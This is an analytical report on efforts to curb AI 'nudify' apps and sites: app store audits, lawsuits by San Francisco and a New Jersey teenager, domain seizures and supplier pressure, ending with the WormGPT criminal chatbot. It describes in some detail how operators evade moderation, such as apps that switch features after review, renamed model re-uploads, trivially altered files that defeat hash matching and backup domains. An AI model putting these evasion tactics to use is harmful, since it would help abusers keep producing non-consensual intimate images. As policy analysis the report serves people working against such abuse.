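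In January, the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* listed 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could undress a woman in a photograph. Thirty-eight were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps, some of which only showed the woman in a bikini. The project, which investigates large technology companies, searched both stores for words such as "nudify", added apps from a list supplied by CNBC, and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women.

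Apple and Google already banned such apps. Google's policy prohibits apps "that claim to undress people", including those sold as a joke. After CNBC asked about the findings, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31.

In March, ISD searched both stores for terms that promoters of nudify apps commonly use and still found many such apps. In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms. Apple then removed 15 more apps and Google seven. When ISD repeated its March searches in June, it found no nudify apps.

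| Audit in 2026 | Method | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | Searches, plus apps from a list, all checked by hand | 47 apps | 55 apps |
| ISD, March | Searches for common promotional terms | Numerous apps | Numerous apps |
| Tech Transparency Project, April | Top ten results for seven terms | 18 of 46 apps | 20 of 49 apps |
| ISD, June | The March searches again | None | None |

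The April audit covered only the top results, to see where the stores' own search systems sent people, so its lower totals do not show that the stores had fewer nudify apps than in January. About 40 per cent of the apps that came up in each store could digitally undress women. Apple's automatic search suggestions led to nine nudify apps and Google's to two, and both companies sold advertisements for such apps in the results.

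Some of the apps that stayed on sale changed between the Tech Transparency Project's two audits. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart all made nudes in January but refused when tested again, although they would still put the woman in a bikini. The developer of another app, which ran on Grok, said he had not known it could produce such images and tightened its settings. Pressure can therefore change a general photo app for at least a couple of months, probably because its developer has other customers to keep. A developer who sells little except fake nudes would lose most of his income by making the same change.

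The apps in the January audit had 705 million downloads in total, and those in the April audit had 483 million. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse because they include people who installed a face-swapping or video app for harmless reasons, such as putting a friend's face on a film poster.

### Why the June search found nothing

ISD reads its June result as a sign that both stores had acted against apps that openly sell undressing. That is probably right, but ISD could have found the same result if developers had rewritten their descriptions or the stores had blocked certain search words. ISD also warns that keyword searches are likely to miss general editing apps that people misuse.

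Face-swapping apps are the clearest example. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 by hand and found that 109 could make a fake nude, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 refused only some attempts, and the other 30 refused every time. Eric Zeng, one of the researchers, told Indicator that nobody had designed the underlying models to prevent this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions.

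People also find apps through advertisements. In July the Tech Transparency Project reported finding sexually explicit advertisements for AI apps on Facebook and Instagram, placed through a Chinese advertising reseller. One advertised app disappeared from Google Play on 21 July, according to Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026). Tapping such an advertisement takes someone straight to the app's page, so removing apps from search results doesn't stop them from reaching it.

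A large removal has only a temporary effect if developers keep adding apps and the store gets no faster at finding them. Suppose developers get ten new nudify apps into a store each week, and each stays up for 12 weeks before somebody reports it. About 120 will be available at any time. If the store removes them all in one day, there will be 120 again 12 weeks later. If it instead finds each new app within two weeks, the number stays at about 20. Nobody has published the real figures, but this example suggests that regulators should ask how long nudify apps stay in the store, as well as how many it has removed.

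Removals may also send users elsewhere. In a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half said they had used a nudify tool to make an image of themselves or someone else. Claims Journal reports that Chad Steel, who led the survey, said many teenagers already know how to reach these services through websites or messaging apps. Removals can still protect teenagers who don't know how, and those who would hesitate to use an unfamiliar website.

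### San Francisco's letters

In May a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that joined it. In July San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that within 28 days Apple remove eight apps, Google remove five, and both stop working with the developers.

TechSpot reports that in the letters, Chiu accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" illegal sales of fake pornography because they host the apps, handle in-app payments and keep part of the money. Their commission can be as high as 30 per cent. The apps in the April audit had earned more than $122 million over their lifetimes, so the stores' share could be up to about $37 million, though some of that came from harmless uses.

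The focus on payments may help the city get around Section 230, but the companies could answer that collecting a commission from every developer is part of running a store. They could also point out that all 13 apps were presented mainly as face-swapping tools. AB 621's presumption covers only services whose primary purpose is sexual deepfakes, and a face-swapping app may have another purpose. The city's evidence about purpose differs between apps. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, one app's website showed more than a dozen image styles, many of them sexualised, and another advertised "free and uncensored" videos.

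The city got most of what it wanted before any court considered these questions. Engadget's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* reports that Google had deleted "hundreds" of apps with nudifying features, including the five in the letter. Of the eight Apple apps in the letter, Apple said it had removed three, was closing their developers' accounts, and had told four others to fix violations or face removal. Both replies were public within about two days.

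Under a liability rule based on knowledge, a store has a strong reason to act once Chiu names an app, because it can no longer claim ignorance. It has much less reason to test the hundreds of similar apps that nobody has named, since finding a problem would give it the knowledge that makes it liable. The word "recklessly" in California's law partly addresses this weakness, because a store that ignores an obvious pattern may be reckless. A duty to test image apps regularly would address it more directly.

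### Apps that change after review

Apple and Google check apps before publishing them, but the check works only if they see what customers will see. On 2 November, WIRED published an investigation into a network that got past this check. According to Gangwar's (2026) summary, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, more than 400 linked apps and websites posed as innocent tools, and the apps revealed a hidden deepfake interface after installation. The investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong.

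Review before publication misses such apps because much of what an app displays may not be in the file the developer submits. Many ordinary apps fetch text, pictures and menus from the developer's server each time they open, which is how a news app shows today's news without a new version. A dishonest developer can have the server send a harmless screen during review and something else later, or send different screens to different people, so even a careful reviewer may approve the app.

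Apple removed 19 apps after the investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The total of 400 includes websites and apps for Google's store, so subtracting 19 from it doesn't give the number Apple left on sale.

Apple had changed its rules on 16 October, more than two weeks before WIRED published (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*). Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, describes two changes. Guideline 1.2, on moderation, now explicitly covers non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI, which apps must prevent and remove. A new guideline, 2.5.19, deals with "bait-and-switch" apps, which show one purpose during review and unlock another after approval. Developers of these apps can lose their accounts as well as the apps.

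The bait-and-switch rule adds little to Apple's earlier rules. Apple had already threatened in its *App Review Guidelines* (2025) to expel any developer who tried to trick the review process, and it acknowledged in its October announcement that it had long prohibited both nudify apps and hidden features. The software developer Michael Tsai argues in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (2026) that Apple's reviewers cannot prevent bait-and-switch apps and can only punish developers afterwards.

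The moderation rule may matter more, because most of the apps in the January audit were general editors that failed to block an obvious misuse, rather than disguised apps. Several of their developers replied that they had never intended this use. Under the new wording, an app that makes the images breaks the rule whatever its developer intended. Apple could enforce the rule with the Tech Transparency Project's method, which needs only an ordinary account, a picture of an invented woman and a few requests.

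To catch disguised apps, testers would have to recheck them at unpredictable times after publication and open them as customers do, including through advertisements. A store could also delay paying the developers of new image apps for some months, as banks did with risky merchants in the spam trade. A developer who expected to lose both the app and the money would have less reason to submit another under a new name.

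Stricter enforcement also creates a risk for honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who once ran Apple's App Review and is quoted by Tsai, says that since about mid-2026 the review team has been closing developer accounts for dishonesty with no apparent outside check. In his time, a separate fraud team made those decisions. He describes a notice to the developer of an AI photo app that identified no app, version, date or screenshot. A small company can lose all its apps when its account is closed, including unrelated ones. This is Shoemaker's version, and Apple may see the case differently, but such a vague notice would be very hard to appeal.

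### Add-ons renamed "Test model"

A phone app removed from a store usually depends on a server that its developer has to keep running. A model add-on does not, so copies people have already downloaded still work after a model host deletes it. Those copies can quickly reappear online, as they did after Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, following pressure from payment firms.

Civitai users began using the chat service Discord to organise an archive before the ban on models of real people was official. They downloaded models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some shared a program that could move them in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, or roughly one in ten. The true share may be higher, since the archive was still growing and copies may have gone to other hosts.

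The uploaders gave the files names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so a search on Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find the model of her. Users needed a separate index website, where they could enter a model's old name or address and get a link to the new copy. The collection depended heavily on this index, so taking it offline would have made thousands of files nearly impossible to find, at least for newcomers.

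Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the files. Its content policy prohibited sexual content used for harassment or made without explicit consent, but did not explicitly prohibit models that reproduce real people. That distinction is defensible for some models, such as the two re-uploaded ones that depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to mock. But the great majority of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities and came from a collection that Civitai had deleted because of its link to abuse.

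Hugging Face could have found the exact copies by comparing file hashes, without looking at any pictures. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents, so identical files have the same hash even if their names differ. Civitai identifies each model by its hash. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich had compiled a list of the deleted models with their hashes, and the reporter used it to trace the copies. A host could check every stored file and new upload against the same list.

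Hash matching would stop bulk uploads by people who don't bother to alter the files, and it costs very little. A determined uploader could get around it by making a trivial change to a file, which produces a different hash. Matching also gives a host knowledge of particular files, and in Britain a host that then leaves them up can lose its protection from the new offence.

Cui and colleagues found that most models on the archive site 4chan users relied on in early 2026 were still available there after their original host had deleted them at least once.

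### GitHub and programs with several uses

GitHub, which hosts software code rather than finished services, has been removing deepfake programs since it banned copies of DeepNude in 2019. It later adopted a general rule against projects that are designed to make non-consensual intimate images with AI or that encourage people to make them. The rule depends on a project's purpose, much as the British offence does.

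This works when a developer describes a program as a way to undress women in images. It is harder to apply to face-swapping software, which film-makers and satirists also use, because its developer can keep the code online by not mentioning pornography. In January 2025, WIRED still found more than a dozen programs on GitHub that people had used to make sexual deepfakes.

Removal is also less complete on a code host than in an app store. GitHub encourages users to copy and improve each other's projects, and anyone who downloads a project normally gets its entire history. If GitHub deletes the original, any of those people can publish it again under another name, but the project may lose its maintainer. Image software depends on other programs that change often, so an abandoned tool tends to become harder to install. A newcomer who finds outdated copies without instructions may give up, though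 skilled users will probably repair one.

### Web addresses, delivery and sign-in

Most of the commercial market runs on websites, which can operate without an app store or a model host. They still need several suppliers, and surveys by Lakatos and ISD both found that most sites rely on a few large ones. In the Lakatos survey, Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of 85 sites, and Google sign-in worked on 53.

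ISD concludes that a few decisions by companies such as Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt a disproportionate share of the nudify market. It adds that modern web tools let operators switch suppliers quickly, so companies would have to act together and keep acting. No public record shows what happens when a large supplier drops many nudify sites at once, so we can only infer the likely effects from what each company provides.

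Losing Google sign-in would do the least damage. Customers would have to register with an email address and password, which takes a minute and may put off some who want a quick free picture. Existing customers might lose access to paid credits until the operator moved their accounts. Google's tool for managing measurement and advertising code, which ISD found on 93 sites, matters even less to users because a site can make pictures without it.

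If Cloudflare dropped a site, the operator would need another company to deliver its pages and protect it from attacks, and several firms sell this service. The operator would have the most trouble if the move exposed the company that stores the site, because victims and police could then complain to that company too.

A web address may matter more to a nudify site than to the spam shops that Levchenko and colleagues studied. A spam seller could put a new address in the next batch of emails, but the largest nudify sites depend heavily on people who type the address or have saved it. If a registrar suspends the address, those people see an error message, and the operator has to tell them the new one.

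Operators seem to prepare for removal. ISD examined 28 busy sites by hand and found that a clear majority also used Telegram channels, bots or groups, where an operator could announce a new address. The descriptions of some Telegram bots include a link to a backup and instructions for what to do if Telegram removes the bot. Operators also keep spare websites. ISD found nine addresses that led to the same server and showed the same browser-tab icon, and one site whose pricing page sent customers to another site.

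A supplier that receives a complaint about one site could use these links to find others with the same icon, contact address or terms of service and examine them together, instead of waiting for nine separate complaints. But it would need to check each match. ISD also counted ten sites that shared one address at Vercel, which alone is weak evidence of a common owner because Vercel can serve many unrelated customers from the same address. An operator who learns that suppliers compare icons can also change the icon in a few minutes.

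An operator would take longer to replace a removed site if its suppliers acted together. Suppose Namecheap suspends a site's domain name on Monday. The operator buys a similar one elsewhere, connects it to the same server and is back by Tuesday. If the companies that store and deliver his pages also close his accounts that Monday, he has to replace all three services at once while his customers look for a rival. He may still return within a week, but with fewer customers. The rest go to the rival unless the suppliers act against it too.

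### MrDeepFakes, May 2025

MrDeepFakes, the leading website for sexual deepfake videos, closed permanently in early May 2025 after losing a supplier. It had hosted the forum whose tutorials researchers studied in 2024. In a notice that replaced the home page, the operators said that "a critical service provider" had permanently ended its service and that data loss had made it impossible to continue. They said they would not relaunch and that any site claiming to be a new version was fake. They did not name the supplier or explain why it had left.

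The loss of data probably explains why this case ended differently from most others. Civitai announced a possible replacement for OctoML within days, because it still had its models, its users' accounts and its code. MrDeepFakes was valuable for the videos, the discussions and the reputations of people who made deepfakes for money, all built up over several years. Its operators could have rented another server in an afternoon, but that would not have brought any of this back. A typical nudify site has much less to lose, because an operator who keeps a copy of the model and the website's code can set up the same service elsewhere.

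The supplier may not have been the only reason the site closed. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act days earlier, and within days of the closure Bellingcat and several news organisations named a man they had linked to running the site. Operators who already feared exposure may have welcomed a reason to stop. The case is therefore good evidence that a deepfake community can lose its main site overnight, but weaker evidence that losing a supplier would be enough to close a site whose owners wanted to continue.

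It is also unclear how much abuse the closure prevented. People who had downloaded the videos kept them, and those who had learned to make deepfakes kept the skill and the software. Cui and colleagues found a busy trade in sexual deepfakes on 4chan in early 2026, but they collected no data from before the closure, so they could not tell whether MrDeepFakes' users had moved there. New makers could no longer learn from experienced ones on the site, but by 2025 that mattered less than it once would have, because people can use a nudify site without being taught.

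### Speed, replacement and surviving copies

App stores have the best record of removing apps quickly, at least once someone has identified the app. Companies that provide services to websites could act just as quickly, although there are few public cases. App stores and these companies differ more in what a developer must do to return and what users can still do in the meantime.

| Action | What the developer or user does next | What still works |
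|---|---|---|
| App store removes an app | Submits another app, or uses a website or Telegram bot | Installed copies, usually only while the developer's server runs |
| Model host deletes an add-on | Uploads it again under another name or on another host | Every downloaded copy |
| Code host deletes a program | Publishes a saved copy | Every downloaded copy, until it becomes too outdated to install |
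| Registrar suspends a web address | Buys another and announces it | The service itself, for anyone who finds the new address |
| Delivery or hosting firm drops a site | Moves to another firm | Nothing until the move, apart from pictures already made |
| Google withdraws sign-in | Adds registration by email | Almost everything |

A company that removes a commercial service can interrupt it for every customer at once, because the model runs on the operator's server and customers have only the finished pictures. The interruption is often short, so the company has to keep looking for the same operator under other names. App stores are well placed to do this because they know which account submitted each app, handle the payments, and can test any app on sale at any time.

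Removing a downloadable model works differently, because the host cannot stop people who already have the file from using it. Removal mainly prevents new downloads, so it does less good the longer the file has been up. By the time Civitai banned models of real people, some had been available for two and a half years, and the ones Hawkins and colleagues counted on the site averaged hundreds of downloads each. If a host checks new uploads and removes such a model on the first day, only a handful of copies may exist, and perhaps nobody will care enough to archive it.

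## Can courts and police reach the developers?

A developer who loses a supplier can find another, but a court can forbid him to run any similar site, fine him or send him to prison. But first somebody has to identify him and either arrest him or deliver court papers to him. Several prosecutors, companies and victims have tried since 2024, and most have had trouble finding the developer or making him answer in court.

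### San Francisco's lawsuit

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 popular nudify sites in August 2024. His office found that people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in the first half of that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any unlawful business practice and so lets a prosecutor sue over violations of other laws. The complaint alleges violations of laws including state and federal bans on sharing intimate images without consent. Six defendants also face claims under laws on obscenity and child sexual abuse material, because their sites accepted photographs of children.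 The city wants $2,500 for each violation and an order closing the sites.

This approach let the city build its case on what each site advertised and what the site did with an uploaded photograph. The city did not have to prove which site made a particular victim's picture, which most victims cannot do. Chiu's deputy, Yvonne Meré, told NBC Bay Area that fewer than ten local governments in California can use the law this way, according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

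At first the city did not know who ran several of the sites. It sued those operators as "Does", placeholder names that a plaintiff can replace later, and Chiu said he would identify them through subpoenas, which are legal demands for records. By March 2025 the city had linked ten names to 22 sites, though it had not confirmed every link.

| Defendant | Location given in the complaint | Sites | Position in February 2026 |
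|---|---|---|---|
| Briver LLC | New Mexico | 2 | Settled |
| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | Settled |
| Sol Ecom, Inc. | Los Angeles (a Florida company) | 7 | No result reported |
| Itai Tech Ltd. | Norwich, England | 5 | City expected to win by default |
| Defirex OÜ and CodeBionic Labs OÜ | Tallinn, Estonia | 2 | City expected to win by default |
| One man | Estonia | 1 | No result reported |
| Two men | Spain | 2 | No result reported |
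| One man | China | 2 | City still trying to deliver the papers |

A judge approved the Briver settlement on 30 May 2025. The company agreed to pay $100,000 and to never again run a site that makes sexual deepfakes without consent, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). At $2,500 a violation, the payment equals the penalty for only 40 violations. The permanent ban probably matters more, because if Briver's owners opened another one of these sites, the city could ask the same court to punish them without starting a new case.

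Tang resisted for longer. In June 2025 he was arguing that Section 230 protected him and that his tool was protected speech, according to Particle.news' *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit as 'Deepnude' Owner*. He had settled by February 2026, so his case is unlikely to produce a ruling on either argument.

### Offline, or only blocked in California

Meré told NBC Bay Area that 11 of the sites were "no longer in existence". Chiu was more careful in February 2026, saying that 11 had shut down "at least in California". The city's June 2025 announcement counted ten sites as "offline or no longer accessible in California", without separating the two groups.

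A site can block California by estimating each visitor's location from their internet address and turning away anyone who appears to be there. The model, the server and the payment page keep working for everybody else, and a Californian can get back in with a virtual private network, a common service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else. Because the block depends on the user's location rather than the victim's, a man in Nevada can still upload a photograph of a woman in San Francisco.

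According to the city's March 2025 complaint, at least five of the sites had become inaccessible since the previous version, including both sites linked to the man in China. The city had still not managed to serve him with court papers 11 months later, so a judgment against him can't have caused his sites to close. The city said that some domain registrars and registries (the companies that sell web addresses and those that run endings such as .com) had been willing to help take sites down. Other operators may have closed their sites because they feared the lawsuit.

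A closed site is also easy to replace. The complaint says the two men in Spain moved their "undress" feature to a new website in or after May 2024, before the city sued. They assured customers that the prices, accounts and functions would stay the same. The city believes that the old site took both bank cards and cryptocurrency while the new one took only cryptocurrency, so the men may have been trying to protect the old site's card account. An order against one web address would have achieved little in such a case, so the city wants orders that forbid the operators to open similar sites.

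### Winning against a defendant who never appears

If a defendant receives the court papers and does not respond, the court can issue a *default judgment*, deciding the case without him. Chiu expected at least three, against the English company and the two Estonian ones. An operator who ignored the lawsuit will probably ignore the judgment too, but his suppliers may act on it.

*Boys are taking images of female classmates and using AI to deepfake* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2024) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, who said in the week the city sued that Chiu had "an uphill battle" because so many defendants were abroad. But she said that if they failed to appear, he might obtain orders affecting registrars, web hosts and payment firms that would in effect close the sites. The city has asked for such an order, which would apply to any of these companies that receives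 notice of it, and to companies that provide sign-in, such as Google.

A supplier in California would find it hard to ignore an order like this, but a foreign supplier might not. In November 2025, for example, the American television company DISH won a default copyright judgment of almost $42 million against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company that had served pirate television services. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that the company still welcomes such customers on its website and describes Ukraine there as "much more tolerant to copyright breaches". A nudify operator could move to a similar host but would still need a web address and a way to take payments.

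A defendant who does appear in court can raise defenses. Colleen Chien, a law professor at Berkeley, told KQED that she expected the operators to dispute whether breaking the law in San Francisco could oblige them to close worldwide. Some may already have chosen to block California as a compromise. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts also expected the case to raise First Amendment questions. Default judgments and settlements would leave those questions largely unanswered, so other prosecutors would have little precedent.

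### A teenager's case against ClothOff

A private plaintiff has fewer tools than a city. In 2023 a New Jersey girl's classmate allegedly used ClothOff, one of the best-known nudify services, to turn an Instagram photograph of her at the beach into a nude. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, first sued users of the service, partly to find out which pictures they had used. The claims involved federal child pornography law. In Indicator's *Taking an AI nudifier to court*, Vogt says that defendants facing such claims invoke the Fifth Amendment, which lets them refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, and that it then becomes extremely difficult to learn anything from them.

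In October 2025 the girl, by then 17, sued the service itself in federal court in New Jersey, with help from a legal clinic at Yale. She wants the court to shut ClothOff down and make its owners delete all the images. Vogt believes existing law, including product liability, is enough to win. The defendants are a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people who apparently live in Minsk, Belarus.

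Simply finding the developers has been "a challenge", according to TechCrunch's January 2026 article *A New Jersey lawsuit shows how hard it is to fight deepfake*. By then the deepfake service was no longer available in the two main app stores or on most social networks, but people could still use it through its website and a Telegram bot. The family's lawsuit was still in court when radio station New Jersey 101.5 covered it in 2026.

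San Francisco filed its complaint seven months before the girl filed hers, and it believes ClothOff has a different owner, the Los Angeles company Sol Ecom. Both complaints may be partly right, since one company could hold the web address or collect the money while other people run the software. But two experienced legal teams investigated one of the most heavily reported services in the market and named different owners. An order against the wrong company would leave the service running.

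The girl's lawyers also allege that several other nudify sites send their customers' pictures to ClothOff for processing. If that is true, closing ClothOff would interrupt all of them at least briefly, and its records would help to show how businesses in this market are connected. The lawyers would normally get those records through *discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant evidence, but they can't get them this way from a defendant who never appears in court.

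An earlier criminal case over images made with ClothOff had not stopped the service. According to New Jersey 101.5, the girl's lawsuit says that people used ClothOff in September 2023 to make abuse images of 21 girls in Spain, aged 11 to 17. This appears to be the case in the town of Almendralejo. O'Brien and Hadero report that a juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils there to a year's probation. The tool was still easy to find online afterwards. The European Commission had told a Spanish member of the European Parliament that ClothOff did not seem to fall under the EU's online safety rules because it was not a large enough platform.

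Other families have sued whoever they could identify. More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued a private school in Pennsylvania after male pupils allegedly made hundreds of sexual deepfakes of at least 59 girls. Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* describes the other defendants as "several unnamed artificial intelligence companies". In January 2026 three Arizona women sued several men and companies over AI-made pornography based on their Instagram posts, according to Axios' *Arizona women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026). A school has an address and probably insurance, so it is a more promising defendant than an anonymous website, even though it did not build the tool.

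### Meta's lawsuit and a ruling in Moscow

Meta had an easier task in June 2025, when it sued Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the CrushAI nudify apps. Joy Timeline had kept advertising on Facebook and Instagram after Meta removed earlier ads. Meta knew which company to sue and filed the case in Hong Kong, where Joy Timeline is based, so it did not have to persuade an American court to take jurisdiction over a foreign business.

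The lawsuit also has a smaller aim, which is to stop Joy Timeline from advertising CrushAI on Meta's platforms, according to Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps*. Even if Meta wins, Joy Timeline can still run the apps and advertise them elsewhere. After Meta sued, Indicator still found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram between 10 September and early December 2025. The count does not show whether Joy Timeline placed any of them, but it suggests that suing one advertiser did little to deter the rest. Meta says some advertisers quickly register new web addresses to replace the ones it blocks.

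Russia's internet regulator, Roskomnadzor, won a case over a foreign site without publicly naming its operator. The site invited users to undress a girlfriend with AI. In October 2026 a Moscow court agreed that it violated people's privacy. The court declared unlawful both the photographs of Russians that users had uploaded and any images made from them, according to the radio station Говорит Москва's *Суд в Москве запретил создавать с помощью ИИ обнажённые фото россиян*. The case concerned only this service, although the newspaper Коммерсантъ's *ИИ раздел под статью* (2026) presented the decision as a ban on generating nude images of Russian citizens. The ruling gives Roskomnadzor a basis for blocking the site inside Russia, but, like a block in California, that would leave the site open to users elsewhere.

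Indicator reported in September 2025 that the Australian government was moving to ban nudify tools altogether through legislation.

### Seizing a web address

American prosecutors have used a faster method against sites that publish deepfakes. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized two web addresses that led to sexual deepfakes of famous women. It was the first such seizure under the Take It Down Act, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The Act lets the government confiscate property, including web addresses, used to help commit the offence of publishing these images.

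Prosecutors can seize a site's address without finding its operator. They obtain a warrant, and the company that controls the address changes its records so that visitors see a police notice instead of the site. Both seized addresses ended in .com, which an American company runs, so the warrant worked regardless of where the owner lived. Only one of the 22 addresses in San Francisco's complaint ends in .com, although American companies also run several of the other endings. An operator who expects a seizure can choose an ending run from a less cooperative country.

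A seizure does not delete the files on the server, so an operator who is still free can republish them at another address. On 10 June French police also arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice whom they accuse of being an administrator. Italian police had alerted the Americans and shared evidence with France under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cooperation against cybercrime. Investigators identified about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, as well as 200,000 user accounts.

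In September the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, announced that his office had seized 12 more deepfake sites, in what it believes is the largest seizure of its kind. The sites showed about 1,200 people, most of them public figures. Cole (2026), in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites*, reports that Bragg relied on a New York law against sexual deepfakes and said his office could act against any site "accessible from Manhattan". On that view, Bragg could act against operators anywhere in the world unless they block visitors from New York. The people who ran and used the sites were under investigation, but Cole reports no arrests.

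All 14 seized addresses belonged to sites that published images. Such sites are much easier targets than nudify services because an investigator can open a page, recognise the woman in the picture and ask whether she consented. Federal agents interviewed one victim before the June seizure. A nudify site normally shows its picture only to the customer who ordered it.

The Take It Down Act also fits publishers better than developers, because its criminal provisions punish publication. Prosecutors could argue that a nudify site's address helps its customers commit that offence. They would probably have to connect the site to a particular image that somebody later published, and victims face the same problem of proof. The June seizure did not test this argument. Closing the 14 sites removed some of the places where people could show off such images, but it did not take away anyone's means of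 making new ones.

### Visits before and after

Indicator found that ten of the leading nudify sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. During those six months, San Francisco announced its first settlement and Meta sued Joy Timeline. If these cases had reduced the use of nudify tools, we might expect visits to have fallen.

This is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. At least five of San Francisco's sites were already offline in March 2025, so their users had moved to a rival or given up before the comparison began. Sites that closed would also tend to drop off a list of leading sites. A 4 per cent rise on about 9.6 million visits is only about 400,000 visits, which could easily be ordinary monthly variation.

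San Francisco's lawsuit looks more effective if the comparison starts before it was filed. The 16 sites the city sued averaged at least 2.1 million visits a month each in the first half of 2024, whereas the ten leading sites averaged about 1 million each in October 2025. The lawsuit may have contributed to a real fall, but the city and Indicator looked at different sites and may have measured visits differently. Any fall did not last, as the ten most visited sites averaged 3.8 million visits each in October 2026. The market is therefore probably not shrinking, even allowing for changes in which sites were in the top ten.

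ClothOff's figures are hard to interpret for another reason. Its main web address had 1.98 million visits in October 2025, after San Francisco had sued the service. That was more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. The rise may have been a partial recovery from a fall the previous winter rather than new growth, since New Jersey 101.5 reports that ClothOff had over 3 million users in November 2024. San Francisco's complaint also lists five addresses under the ClothOff name. If one of them closed and its users switched to the main address, visits there would rise even if no more people were using the service.

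A fairer test would add up visits to all the web addresses that an operator and his main rivals control, from a few months before a lawsuit to a year after it. Analytics companies already sell estimates of such visits, but there is no reliable list of which addresses belong to which operator. San Francisco has probably come closest to compiling one.

### Why some operators answered and others did not

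Both defendants who settled with San Francisco were in the United States, where a court can enforce a judgment against a person's home or bank account. The three companies that the city expected to win default judgments against were in England and Estonia. Because they were registered, the city had an address for the court papers, but nobody had to come to San Francisco and answer. The complaint named no company for the man in China, and the city could not deliver the papers to him.

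A company's registered address can also be of little use. The two Estonian companies share a registered address and a contact address, which may mean they have the same owner or just use the same agent for paperwork. Sol Ecom's main place of business was an apartment in Los Angeles, within the court's reach, yet the city had announced no settlement with it by February 2026. ClothOff responded to the New Jersey case in the press, claiming to have safeguards against images of minors and people who had not consented, so a service that is easy to contact can still be hard to bring to court.

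Criminal law can reach a foreign developer if the authorities manage to detain him. The Ukrainian developer of OnlyFake, a website that used AI to make fake identity documents, spent a year in jail before a federal judge in Manhattan decided that was enough punishment, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. A year in jail deters developers much more than a default judgment they can ignore. But no nudify developer in the cases above has faced anything similar, and the arrest in Nice concerned a site that published images.

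That arrest required police from two European countries and American investigators, and the site's victims included heads of state and members of royal families. New York's seizure also mainly involved famous people. Bragg encouraged other victims to come forward, but police may be less willing to organise an international investigation for a teacher whose colleague made a fake nude of her.

Lawsuits are slow and expensive even for a large city. Seven lawyers signed San Francisco's March 2025 complaint. After 18 months of litigation the city had two settlements and 11 sites closed or blocked, and the following month ISD found 181 sites operating. In July 2026 Chiu got a much quicker response from Apple and Google, which had known addresses, lawyers in California and a reason to reply.

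## Do the lessons carry over to more dangerous AI?

Payment firms, app stores and hosts can put pressure on a nudify service because its operator sells to strangers. Small developers also make tools for fraud and hacking, and one such developer might adapt a biological model to help make a weapon. The developers of these products rely on other people for different things, so different measures work against them.

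| Product | Customers | Advertising | Payment | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify service | The general public | Search engines, app stores, social media | Many small purchases | Website, app or bot |
| Chatbot for fraud or hacking | Criminals | Criminal forums, Telegram | Fewer, larger subscriptions | Server or Telegram bot |
| Voice-cloning scam | None, if the scammer uses the tool himself | None | The victim's own bank transfer | Sometimes a rented server |
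| Adapted biological model | None, if its maker uses it himself | None | None for the model, though laboratory supplies cost money | None, if it runs at home |

### WormGPT and its imitators

In 2023 a programmer began selling a chatbot called WormGPT on HackForums, an English-language forum where many hacking tools are sold. He advertised it as a way to do "all sorts of illegal stuff". Krebs on Security (2023) reported prices from €500 to €5,000, and the programmer said about 200 customers had paid.

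WormGPT was less original than its advertising suggested. It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight language model with 6 billion parameters. Its programmer admitted that it was no different from "any other uncensored AI", apart from the large amount of data behind it. It could still do harm. When the security company SlashNext asked it for an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, it wrote a persuasive one.

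Krebs identified the programmer without a court order. HackForums lets users look up a member's former nicknames, and his earliest one led to a TikTok account and then to the Instagram page of a 23-year-old man in Porto, Portugal. He answered questions freely and said he was now blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime, but he was still telling forum users that WormGPT would write malware.

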